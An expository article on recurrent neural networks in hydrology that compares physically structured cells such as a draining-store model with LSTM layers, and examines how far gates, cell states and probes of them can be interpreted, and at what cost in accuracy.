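# Recurrent cells built for known dynamics and general LSTM layers: interpretability and its cost in accuracy

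## Recurrent networks, the LSTM and a cell with one meaningful parameter

A recurrent neural network is a model for data that arrive in order, such as daily rainfall, speech or the load on a beam. It processes one step at a time and carries forward a state, a set of numbers that summarises the earlier steps. The long short-term memory (LSTM) layer is one of the most widely used designs. It can learn a wide range of behaviour from examples alone, but its parameters, the hundreds or thousands of numbers set during training, have no stated meaning.

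Engineers and scientists often know more about a process than is built into a general LSTM layer. They may know that a tank drains faster the fuller it is, or that a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch. They can then use that equation as the network's step-by-step rule and fit only its constants to data. The constants of such a *structured cell* have names and units, but the cell may predict worse than an LSTM if the real tank or spring departs from the equation. Anyone choosing between the two needs to know whether the fitted constants measure the quantities they are named after, and how much accuracy is lost by imposing the equation. Most of the evidence comes from river-flow prediction, because hydrologists have run both kinds of model on hundreds of catchments (areas of land that each drain to one point on a river).

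### One rule, applied at every step

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write a recurrent network as h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) is the input at step t, h is the state, and f is the same function at every step. Another function computes the prediction from the state.

Hydrologists were using this form before they used neural networks. *NeuralHydrology* (Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues, 2019) compares a conventional river model with an LSTM. Both have a rule for updating the state and a rule for computing the output. Both also have parameters, which are set during training and then stay constant while the state changes daily. But a hydrologist chooses the conventional model's update rule in advance, whereas the LSTM learns its own from the data.

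Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. The network runs through a sequence, and the training program compares the network's prediction with the measurement. The program then works backwards from the last step to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. Because the same parameters act at every step, the program adds up their effects across all the steps. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process. This procedure, called backpropagation through time, works poorly when the prediction depends on inputs many steps back. In the *NeuralHydrology* experiments, the network used 365 days of weather to predict one day's flow. If each step back multiplies the error signal by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it is left after a hundred steps, and the network learns almost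 nothing about what happened that long ago.

### The LSTM and the GRU

The LSTM's remedy is a separate memory, the cell state, and three gates that control it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, recomputed at every step, that scales what the cell keeps, writes or releases. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, give the equations in the form now common in hydrology:

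| Equation | What it computes |
|---|---|
| i(t) = σ(W_i x(t) + U_i h(t−1) + b_i) | input gate: how much to write |
| f(t) = σ(W_f x(t) + U_f h(t−1) + b_f) | forget gate: how much to keep |
| o(t) = σ(W_o x(t) + U_o h(t−1) + b_o) | output gate: how much to release |
| g(t) = tanh(W_g x(t) + U_g h(t−1) + b_g) | candidate: the content on offer for writing |
| c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t) | new cell state |
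| h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)) | the layer's output |

The vector x(t) holds the inputs, such as the day's rain and temperature, and h(t−1) is the layer's output from the previous step. The matrices W and U and the vectors b are the parameters, with one set for each gate and one for the candidate. The function σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose one cell's state is 2.0, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.5 and its candidate is 0.4. The new cell state is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.0. If the output gate is 0.5, the cell outputs 0.5 × tanh(2.0), or about 0.48.

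Designers introduced gates because the error signal in an ungated network tends to fade as it travels back through many steps. A cell whose forget gate stays near 1 passes its content forward, and the error backward, almost unchanged.

The original LSTM had only input and output gates, according to the history in *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015). Later researchers added the forget gate so that the network could reset its memory. Greff and colleagues also ran 5,400 training experiments on speech, handwriting and music with eight variants of the design. They found that none of the variants improved significantly on the standard version, and that the forget gate and the final tanh were the most critical parts.

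Cho and colleagues introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU) as a simpler alternative to the LSTM. It merges the cell state with the output and has two gates. A reset gate r(t) = σ(W_r x(t) + U_r h(t−1)) controls how much of the old state enters the candidate h̃(t) = tanh(W x(t) + U (r(t) ⊙ h(t−1))). An update gate z(t) = σ(W_z x(t) + U_z h(t−1)) then blends the old state with the candidate to give h(t) = z(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h̃(t). The weights on the old state and the candidate always sum to one, whereas an LSTM sets the two weights separately.

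### A store that drains

Now take a store of water that releases a fixed fraction of its content every day:

S(t+1) = S(t) + P(t) − S(t)/k

S is the stored water and P the day's rain, both in millimetres, and S(t)/k is the day's outflow. The single parameter, k, is measured in days. With k = 10 days, 100 mm in store and no rain, the outflow on successive days is 10 mm, 9 mm and 8.1 mm. With a steady rain of 5 mm a day, the store would settle at 50 mm, where inflow and outflow balance. In general, the steady level is k times the daily rain, so k is the average time water spends in the store.

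The store's equation can be rearranged as S(t+1) = (1 − 1/k) S(t) + P(t), which resembles the LSTM's cell-state equation with the forget gate fixed at 0.9, the input gate fixed at 1 and the rain as the content to write. Wang and Gupta (2023), in *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine-Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems*, base a design on this resemblance. They write the outflow as a gate times the content of the store. A constant gate gives the draining store above, which hydrologists call a linear reservoir, and a gate that varies with the content gives a nonlinear one. The GRU is also related to this store. Cho and colleagues describe its update gate as an adaptive version of a leaky integrator, and the draining store is a leaky integrator with a constant leak rate.

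The store resembles an LSTM only in part. In the store, 1/k sets both how much water leaves S and how much appears as outflow, because they are the same water. An LSTM can erase content without releasing it, and can release a signal without erasing anything. The LSTM also has far more parameters. The *NeuralHydrology* network, small by present standards, had ten cells and five weather inputs, which by the equations above makes 640 parameters in the LSTM layer alone. The store has one, which a training program can fit by the same descent on the error. However, the store alone is too simple to predict a real river, since it leaves out evaporation and snow.

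### Three things people call interpretability

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and that researchers often claim it without saying which one they mean. Calling the store interpretable and the LSTM uninterpretable is therefore unclear unless we specify the meaning. For recurrent cells, it helps to distinguish meaningful parameters, meaningful states, and explanations produced after training.

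Here, a parameter is meaningful if it has a unit and stands for something outside the model. This is close to what Lipton calls decomposability, where every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A hydrologist can judge whether k = 10 days is plausible for a given hillside before seeing any predictions, but nobody can judge an entry in the matrix W_f that way, especially since many different settings of an LSTM's weights give identical predictions.

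However, a simple model's parameters do not always mean what they appear to mean. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system. Similarly, if a model of a snowy catchment has no separate store for snow, training may adjust k to reproduce the delay between snowfall and melt, and k would then no longer measure how fast the ground drains.

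Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, reserve "interpretability" for the structure of a model and use "explainability" for the link between the model and what a science already knows. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable with the right gravitational constant or a wrong one. Similarly, the draining store is easy to follow whatever the value of k, but whether the fitted value describes real ground is a separate and harder question.

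A model's state can be meaningful even when its parameters are not. The store's S is an amount of water, and one could compare it with the level in a well. An LSTM's weights have no individual meaning and its cell state has no unit, but one entry of that state might still track the snowpack, rising all winter and falling at the thaw.

Researchers can look for explanations of a trained model's predictions without changing the model. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert and colleagues used integrated gradients to count how many past days mattered for each prediction. This method moves the inputs gradually from a blank baseline to their actual values and credits each input with its share of the change in the output. In a snow-fed basin, the count was below 10 to 20 days in summer and reached 140 to 150 days by the spring melt, which is about what a hydrologist would expect.

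Such a result is useful, but less informative than a named parameter. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation that copied a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and that one which agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. That argument applies most strongly to explanations that are simplified copies of a model. Rudin's complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier, is closer to the river case. These maps show which parts of the input a network uses, but not how it uses them. Similarly, knowing that 150 days matter does not explain how the network turns them into a flow.

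### Does legibility cost accuracy?

Interpretable models are commonly expected to be less accurate. Gambhir and colleagues describe this trade-off in terms of expressivity, the range of functions that a model can approximate. One model is more expressive than another if it can approximate at least everything the other can. In this sense, the trade-off is hard to deny for the draining store and the LSTM. After a burst of rain, the store's output can only decline exponentially, at a rate set by k. An LSTM layer with enough cells can closely imitate any of those declines and can also produce many other responses. Wang and Gupta accept that constraints such as conservation of mass reduce what a network can learn, but they add that the right constraints may help it outside the range of its training data.

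But a narrower range of functions reduces accuracy only if the real process falls outside that range and the data suffice to find the better function. Rudin objects that people tend to assume this loss of accuracy instead of showing it, and calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Rudin's main example is a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which learning methods become less explainable as they become more accurate. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no scale. Rudin contrasts it with a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The substantial gains came from interpreting the models, finding faults in the data and reprocessing the data, and the most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful features.

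This objection covers structured cells, since Rudin counts physical constraints among the things that can make a model interpretable. The evidence for it is less directly relevant, because it comes mostly from criminal justice, credit, health and energy reliability, and Rudin makes the claim most firmly for data whose columns are already meaningful. A weather record has meaningful columns too, but none of them records how much snow has piled up since November. Either a modeller has to build that quantity into the model, or the network has to construct it in its state. The objection therefore puts the burden of proof on those who claim that interpretability reduces accuracy, but it does not establish that river models lose no accuracy.

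Later work outside hydrology is mixed on whether interpretable models are less accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) revisits the credit-scoring work of Bruce Hoadley, who tried many ways of making the models more complex and gained nothing on test data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an interpretable model did slightly worse than an opaque one, scoring 0.900 against 0.917 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

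*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) observes that even when an interpretable model is equally accurate, it takes considerable expert work to set up. That seems right for structured cells, because somebody must know the equation first. For rivers, LSTMs were much more accurate than conventional models for years, but Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, matched single LSTMs on three continents with a process-based model of 35 parameters per catchment.

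### The score and the data

"Matched" here refers to the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), the usual score for predicted flow:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the observed flows from their mean)

Suppose a river carries 2, 4 and 6 units of water on three days and a model predicts 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. The squared deviations from the observed mean of 4 are 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The NSE is 1 minus the ratio of these sums, or 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect model scores 1, a model as accurate as always predicting the mean scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The *NeuralHydrology* paper treats values above 0.7 as reasonably good.

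Squaring gives floods a heavy weight, so one day with an error of 10 mm counts as much as a hundred days with errors of 1 mm. A model can therefore score well and still predict the low flows of a dry summer poorly. Dividing by the river's variability makes scores comparable between large and small rivers. If every flow in the example were ten times smaller, the squared errors would shrink a hundredfold but the NSE would stay at 0.75. When Kratzert and colleagues trained a single network on 531 basins, they likewise scaled each basin's squared errors by the variability of its flow, so that large wet basins would not dominate the training. With this many basins, researchers usually report the median NSE.

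Those 531 basins come from CAMELS (Catchment Attributes and Meteorology for Large-sample Studies), a collection of 671 US catchments with relatively little human interference, ranging from 4 to 25,000 square kilometres. It contains daily weather and streamflow for each catchment, along with fixed attributes of climate, soil, vegetation and terrain. The set of 531 leaves out basins larger than 2,000 square kilometres and those whose area is in serious doubt.

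Other countries have followed with their own collections. The reference list of *AIFL* (2026), a paper on a global flow-forecasting model, includes sets of 671 catchments in Great Britain, 897 in Brazil and 1,582 in Germany. It lists 222 for Australia, whereas Xia uses 561, so anyone comparing papers has to check which catchments each one used. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) combines ten European collections into a set of 2,215 gauging stations. Caravan, which *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) uses alongside the US data, puts several national sets into one format and covers 6,830 catchments.

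These data are excellent for judging a model's accuracy but less useful for judging what its internal states mean, because the US collection has no measurements of the water stored in snow, soil or the ground beneath. To test whether an LSTM's cell states followed those stores, Kratzert and colleagues had to compare them with the stores simulated by a conventional model in the *NeuralHydrology* work.

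## Why an LSTM's gates are hard to read

With the right weights, a single unit of an LSTM layer (one entry of the cell state, together with its three gates) can act as the draining store. If every weight that links the gates to the inputs or to the layer's previous output is zero, each gate depends only on its bias and stays constant. A forget bias of 2.2 gives a forget gate of σ(2.2) = 0.9, and large positive biases hold the input and output gates very close to 1. If straight lines also replace both tanh functions and the candidate is the day's rain in millimetres, the cell-state equation becomes the store's, with k = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 days. A final weight of 0.1 turns the content into the day's outflow. A reader can work out k from the forget bias and change k by changing that bias. For example, lowering the bias from 2.2 to 1.4 cuts k from ten days to five.

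In *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, Hirschi (2026) proved a version of this for the moisture in dead wood, which wildfire forecasters need to know. A stick in the 10-hour class closes about 63% of the gap between its own moisture and its equilibrium with the air in ten hours. In hourly steps, its moisture follows z(t) = a z(t−1) + (1 − a) X(t), where X is the equilibrium moisture and a = e^(−1/10), or 0.905. (The store's 0.9 is slightly lower because it drains once a day instead of continuously.) Hirschi fixed the forget gate at a and the input gate at 1 − a, and showed that the cell state then follows this equation exactly. The output gate can approach but never reach 1, so the unit's output has a very small error. In a simulation of an object cooling from 50 degrees to 20, the largest error was about 0.002 degrees.

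A trained LSTM, by contrast, has many units, gates that vary, output that feeds back into those gates, and curved tanh functions. Each of these properties makes the forget gate, or the state it controls, harder to interpret.

### Gates that change at every step

Suppose training gives the forget gate a weight of −0.1 for each millimetre of rain. On a dry day the gate is still 0.9, but on a day with 20 mm of rain it is σ(2.2 − 2.0) = 0.55. The formula for k gives 10 days on the dry day and 2.2 days on the wet one. The gate's value therefore changes with the rain, and the parameters are the weights and bias used to compute it.

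A hydrologist could still interpret a gate that depends only on rainfall by plotting it against rainfall and judging the curve. The same method would work for a gate that depends on the unit's own content, as in the nonlinear reservoir that Wang and Gupta describe. But each gate in an LSTM layer also depends on the previous outputs of all the other units, so a plot would need an axis for each of those outputs, and none of them has a predefined physical meaning.

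Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined a network with 1,300 LSTM units that had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. In a sentence such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the network has to retain the singular number of "boy" past the plural "cars" to choose the right verb form. The researchers switched off each unit in turn and found only two whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences. Without the first, accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun fell from 92% to 48%, and without the second, accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun fell from 87% to 54%.

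The gates of these two units follow a clear sequence. At the subject, the forget gate drops and clears the old content, while the input gate opens and admits the new. The forget gate then stays near 1 until the verb, and the output gate opens just before the verb. This sequence explains very well what each unit does, but the forget gate has no characteristic value, because it is near 0 at one word and near 1 at the next.

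The timing also comes from outside the two units. Lakretz and colleagues found another unit, a syntax unit, that tracks whether a phrase separates the subject from its verb and is strongly connected to the two that store number. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes such units as the source of the signal for when to store and when to release. Explaining a number unit's gates therefore requires first explaining the syntax unit, which has gates of its own.

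*The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) argues that the usual account of gated networks has the same gap. It explains long memory by well-chosen gate values, but a recurrent computation has to learn those values, and it suffers from the same fading error signal. The paper tests this on sequences with two informative symbols among many irrelevant ones. The network had to report which of two pairs the symbols came from and whether they were equal. When every training example put the symbols at opposite ends of a long sequence, LSTMs scored about 50%, which is what a network gets by recognising the pair and guessing whether the symbols are equal. When a fifth of the examples put both symbols within the last ten positions, accuracy on the long sequences rose to roughly 90% or more.

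The architecture and the rule to be learned were the same in both cases, but only the mixed examples produced useful gates. A gate therefore reflects the training examples as well as the process that generated them. This also distinguishes it from k, which is supposed to describe the ground.

### Why a forget gate of 0.9 need not mean a ten-day memory

A forget gate close to 1 preserves the error signal along the direct path from one cell state to the next. The usual account, as in the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), leaves out an indirect path. Yesterday's cell state determines yesterday's output, which enters today's gates and candidate, and these determine today's cell state.

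The size of this effect follows from the LSTM equations. Take a layer with one unit, and let u_f, u_i and u_g be the weights on the previous output in the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. The product rule applied to c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) g(t) gives

dc(t)/dc(t−1) = f(t) + c(t−1) · df(t)/dc(t−1) + g(t) · di(t)/dc(t−1) + i(t) · dg(t)/dc(t−1)

The last three derivatives all pass through the previous output, h(t−1) = o(t−1) tanh(c(t−1)). Call the slope of that output s = o(t−1) (1 − tanh²(c(t−1))). The earlier output gate o(t−1) counts as a constant here, because the network computes it before c(t−1) has any effect. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ) and the slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², so

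dc(t)/dc(t−1) = f + s [u_f c(t−1) f(1 − f) + u_i g i(1 − i) + u_g i(1 − g²)]

where f, i and g are today's values. The forget gate is only the first term.

The other terms matter even if the forget gate is constant. Suppose the forget gate is fixed at 0.9, the input gate at 0.5 and the output gate at 0.8, so that u_f and u_i are zero. If the cell state is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.1, the unit is at a steady level, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If u_g is 0.2, the fraction of a small disturbance that survives each day is 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96, which corresponds to a memory of about 27 days. If u_g is −0.2, the fraction is 0.84 and the memory is about 6 days. In the first case the candidate writes some of the old content back each day, and in the second it cancels some. Someone who read the forget gate as the fraction a store retains each day would conclude in both cases that k is 10 days.

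With many units, the derivative becomes a table showing how each unit's state today depends on each unit's state yesterday. For 64 units, the table has 4,096 entries, and the forget gates contribute directly only to the 64 on the diagonal. One unit can lose its content while another keeps a copy and later writes it back. The rate of decay can then be defined only for the layer as a whole. Over two or more days, the output gate adds another path from earlier states to later ones, because it too depends on earlier outputs.

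According to Fan and colleagues, the simple reading is right when the gates and the candidate depend only on the current input, as in two simplified designs called minGRU and minLSTM. This removes the indirect path, so the fraction of an old value that remains is the product of the retention gates since then. With retention gates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 on three successive days, 40.5% of the value remains.

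### Reordered and reversed units

The units in a layer also have no fixed labels. Swapping units 1 and 2, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. The sign of a unit is arbitrary too. Changing the sign of all the weights and the bias that produce a unit's candidate reverses the sign of its cell state and also of its output, since tanh(−c) = −tanh(c). Every weight that carries this output onward, including those to the gates, must then change sign as well. The weight from the unit's output to its own candidate changes sign twice, so it keeps its original value. After these changes, all the gate values and the prediction are the same as before.

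There are n! ways to order n units and 2^n ways to choose their signs, so a layer has n! × 2^n equivalent sets of weights. Two units give 8. Ten units, the size of the early river network in *NeuralHydrology*, give about 3.7 billion, and 64 units give more than 10^108. A rising cell state might therefore mean more snow in one trained network and less snow in another. In the network that Lakretz and colleagues studied, one unit happened to store singular subjects as a negative number.

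Researchers can correct for these symmetries by matching units between two networks by their behaviour and reversing signs where necessary. The more serious problem is that networks can also differ in ways that no such matching would remove. Hirschi trained the same wood-moisture network 100 times, varying the initial weights, the order of the examples and the weather stations held back for validation. Accuracy was similar each time. Because the numbering of units is arbitrary, Hirschi compared the distribution of the 64 forget biases between runs. Reordering the units or reversing their signs would not change that distribution. The distributions looked broadly alike, but a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they were all the same, so at least some of the networks were different solutions. By contrast, the draining store has a single k, and repeated training should return nearly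 the same value if the data are good enough to determine it.

### States without units, spread over many cells

The curved tanh functions take away the unit of measurement. A candidate always lies between −1 and 1, so a day's rain can change the cell state by at most 1. With a weight of 0.1 per millimetre, 10 mm of rain gives a candidate of 0.76, 20 mm gives 0.96 and 40 mm gives just under 1.00. The second 20 mm have almost no effect on what the unit stores. No constant factor converts the cell state back into millimetres, and even a unit that tracks the water in a catchment closely does not measure its amount. (Some structured cells restrict the gates so that they conserve mass, which restores the unit.)

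The quantity of interest may also be spread across several units. Suppose one unit holds snow plus soil water and another holds snow minus soil water. The layers above can recover the snow by adding the two and halving the result, but someone inspecting the units one by one would find neither quantity. Finding such combinations requires a probe, a small model that learns to predict a named quantity from the whole state.

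Lakretz and colleagues found this kind of spreading in a network that also stored the subject's grammatical number in two specialised units. When the verb came soon after the subject, switching off any single unit did little harm. Even with both specialised units left out, a linear model could recover the number from the rest of the network until the next noun overwrote it.

Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, tested whether computation is spread across units for other kinds of data. They trained networks of 32 to 320 units on handwritten digits, stock prices, carbon dioxide levels and protein structure, then isolated individual units and measured their responses to standard test signals. The size of a unit's response was roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of units, which suggests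 that computation is spread more thinly in larger networks. In the protein network, removing any one of 128 units left the error about the same. In the networks for digits and carbon dioxide, the units with the largest responses mattered more than the others, so the degree of spreading depends on the task.

The number of parameters makes each of these problems harder. In a layer with 64 units and 25 inputs, each of the four sets of parameters contains 64 × 25 = 1,600 weights on the inputs, 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights on the previous outputs and 64 biases. That is 90 parameters for a single forget gate, 5,760 per set and 23,040 in all, compared with one for the store. About 71% of the layer's parameters are weights on the previous outputs, which make one unit's gate depend on another unit's history.

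### How often a single unit is readable

Some units do have an obvious meaning. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. One unit started each line at a high value and decayed slowly until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. One kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed the error signal back only 100 characters. They also counted how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. A few forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, but the gates in the first layer mostly stayed between those values.

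These examples show that training can produce readable units, but not that it usually does, because the researchers chose them for being readable. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) write in *LSTMVis* that early work on hidden states found "some interpretable patterns but also significant noise". Lakretz and colleagues give a better idea of how rare such units are, since they tested all 1,300 units in the same way and found two that were essential for carrying grammatical number over a distance. That figure covers one grammatical feature, and other units may well have had roles the test could not detect.

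The search is also easier in text, because quotation marks are visible on the page and a reader can see whether a unit switches on at one. For a river, the quantities a hydrologist would look for, such as soil moisture, change gradually and together, and are often missing from the data.

### What gates can show on average

It may not be necessary to read each gate at each step. If an LSTM has learned a slow process, its forget gates should tend to be high, and averages over a layer or over many similar events might show this pattern even when individual values do not.

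Hirschi's networks allow a direct test because wood in the 10-hour class has a known time scale. The average forget bias was stable over the 100 runs, at 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.04. But σ(1.14) is about 0.76, well below the 0.905 that the wood's time scale implies. Taken literally, a value of 0.76 means a memory of less than four hours. The stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the averages may largely reflect where training began. If the networks used the defaults in Keras, the software library Hirschi refers to, the forget biases started at 1 and the input biases at 0. After training, they averaged 1.14 and 0.11.

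Changes in the bias were more informative than its level. Hirschi took the networks trained on 10-hour wood and adapted them to thinner and thicker pieces by adding one number to all the forget biases and another to all the input biases. A search over possible values chose the pair that best fitted measurements from Oklahoma. Thin wood responds faster, so its forget biases should go down, and those for thick wood should go up. The fixed-gate formula also predicts by how much:

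| Wood class | Forget-bias shift implied by fixed gates | Mean shift found by Hirschi | Range over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour | −2.8 | −1.3 | −3.3 to −0.4 |
| 100-hour | +2.3 | +1.9 | +0.4 to +3.3 |
| 1,000-hour | +4.7 | +1.2 | −4.2 to +3.8 |

For 1-hour and 100-hour wood, the shift had the expected sign in every run. For 1,000-hour wood, the sign was right on average but wrong in some runs. The shifts in the input biases were erratic for all three classes. The sizes of the shifts were also unreliable, especially for 1,000-hour wood. The forget biases evidently controlled how fast the network responded, and raising or lowering them had roughly the effect expected from the draining store, but they could not be used to measure the time scale.

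Hasani and colleagues found something similar when they applied a sudden change in input to isolated units and timed how long each took to settle. In the digit network, the units that settled quickly in isolation also reacted first when the whole network processed a digit. The distribution of settling times barely changed with network size, except in the protein network, which was overfitting. So the mix of fast and slow units seems to reflect the data. However, isolating a unit cuts off feedback from its neighbours, so its settling time can differ from how long the full network retains information.

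Averages over similar events can be more informative than averages over everything. In a successful LSTM run, Fan and colleagues averaged the forget gates separately for informative and irrelevant symbols, and found that the values for irrelevant symbols rose during training. This suggests that the network learned to hold its memory through irrelevant symbols, but they point out that the forget gate alone cannot establish this, since the input gate and the candidate might still be overwriting the state. So they also measured how much the layer's output changed at each symbol, and found smaller changes for the irrelevant ones. For a river, the equivalent would be to compare gates on dry days and on days of snowmelt, and then check that the state itself changed accordingly.

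Gates are easiest to trust in designs like minLSTM, where they depend only on the current input. On a simpler version of the symbol task, with short examples included in training, minLSTM scored 100% at every length tested, while the ordinary LSTM fell to between 85% and 95% on the longer sequences. But minLSTM's gates cannot respond to what the unit already holds, so a single layer could not reproduce a store that releases a larger share of its water as it fills.

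## What can be recovered from a trained LSTM

Researchers can study a trained LSTM one gate at a time, examine its whole cell state at once, or feed it test signals and observe how it responds. The best argument for analyzing a trained LSTM instead of building a structured cell is that the analysis doesn't reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged. Researchers also don't need to know the right equation in advance. The LSTM may have learned a process that is missing from a structured cell, which can contain only the stores its designer thought of.

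A conventional river model has a soil moisture store because a hydrologist put it there. If an LSTM trained only on weather and river flow develops a state that behaves like soil moisture, that is independent evidence that such a store helps explain the flow.

*Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling* (2025) is less optimistic, concluding that neither analyzing models after training nor adding physical constraints has yet resolved the trade-off between accuracy and physical interpretability.

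### Reading soil moisture from the cell state

Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, trained one LSTM with 64 units on 669 British catchments. Its inputs were rainfall, temperature, potential evaporation (what would evaporate if water were unlimited) and 21 fixed attributes of each catchment. Its only target was river flow. They then froze the network, ran it through the weather record and saved the 64 entries of the cell state for each day. Their probe was a weighted sum of those entries:

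ŝ(t) = β₁c₁(t) + β₂c₂(t) + … + β₆₄c₆₄(t) + b

Here ŝ is the estimated soil moisture, and a single set of weights β and a single constant b served all the catchments.

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each of four soil layers. The median correlation with soil moisture was 0.85 for the top 7 cm, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two layers, and 0.77 for the deepest, which reaches down to 289 cm. For snow, they used only the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow, and the median correlation was 0.84. That corresponds to about 71% of the variance, not the 84% given in the paper. A snow probe fitted to all 669 catchments detected no signal, because so few have much snow.

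These figures are impressive for quantities that were not in the network's training data. However, the soil moisture values came from ERA5-Land, which uses a physical model to calculate the state of the land surface from past weather. The probe therefore shows that the LSTM agrees with another model, not with field measurements. The median correlation fell to 0.64 against a satellite product, but that product and ERA5-Land correlate at only 0.50 with each other, so it is unclear how well any probe could do.

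The probe also recovered changes in soil moisture better than its level. In a catchment with unusually dry soil, the estimates rose and fell at the right times but stayed centred on the British average. Giving each catchment its own constant largely removed this error, but the constants come from the soil data and not from the LSTM. A small neural network also did better as a probe, which may mean that the level is present in a form no weighted sum can extract. But a more flexible probe can also work out more for itself, and Lees and colleagues warn that it raises the risk of false positives. (A hybrid model with a soil store avoids this problem, because one can read the store's content directly.)

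### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe with 64 adjustable weights might produce a good match even from unrelated signals. To check this, Lees and colleagues refitted the probe on mismatched data. In one test they paired the cell states of one catchment with the soil moisture of another, and in the other they shifted the cell states by 180 days. The correlations they report alongside these tests for correctly matched data differ slightly from those in their main results.

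| Soil layer | Correct match | Another catchment's states | States shifted 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Every mismatch lowered the correlation, so the cell state does hold information about the particular place and day. But the mismatched correlations are still high. Soils across Britain get wet and dry out at similar times, and another catchment's states are enough for a correlation of about 0.7. The time shift is also a limited test, because shifting a regular yearly cycle by half a year turns it upside down, and a refitted probe can undo this by reversing its weights. Some of the correlation that remains in the last column therefore probably reflects the seasonal cycle.

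Even a perfect control test would not show whether the network uses the information to predict flow. Suppose one unit tracks soil moisture exactly, but every weight that carries its output onward is zero. A probe would recover soil moisture with a correlation of 1, yet deleting the unit would not change any prediction. Real networks are rarely this clear-cut, but soil moisture is roughly recent rain minus recent evaporation, so a weighted sum of signals can approximate it in any network that retains recent weather, for whatever purpose.

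An LSTM with random, untrained weights also carries traces of past weather in its state, so probing one would show how much of the correlation arises without training. To test directly whether a trained LSTM uses the information that the probe reads, a researcher could alter that part of the cell state to represent drier soil and check whether the predicted flow falls. Lakretz and colleagues ran a similar test for grammar and found that accuracy dropped when they switched off units.

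Lees and colleagues ran neither test. They argue that learning the underlying physics is the easiest way to predict flow in hundreds of catchments at once, since the alternative is to learn separate coincidental patterns for each one. That is plausible, but to conclude that the LSTM gets the right results "for physically plausible reasons", they also need evidence that it uses the physical information it contains to make its predictions.

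### Compressing a flood model into six concepts

A soil-moisture probe also does not show whether quantities with familiar names are enough to reproduce the network's predictions. Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026), in *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, tested this by distillation, which means training a simpler model to copy a more complex one. The complex model was an LSTM with 256 units, trained on 5,203 catchments worldwide, and they tried to copy it only on the 10% of days with the highest flow.

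The researchers began with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. For each flood, they summarised the contributions over seven periods. The most recent was the last three days, and the earliest was six months to a year before the flood. An algorithm then sorted floods with similar patterns into six groups, which they named subsurface flow, delayed snowmelt, steep saturated runoff, rainfall-runoff, wet-soil storms and convective flash flood.

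A small neural network learned to convert the LSTM's 256 outputs into six probabilities, p₁ to p₆, one for each concept. The predicted flow is then

ŷ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆p₆ + b

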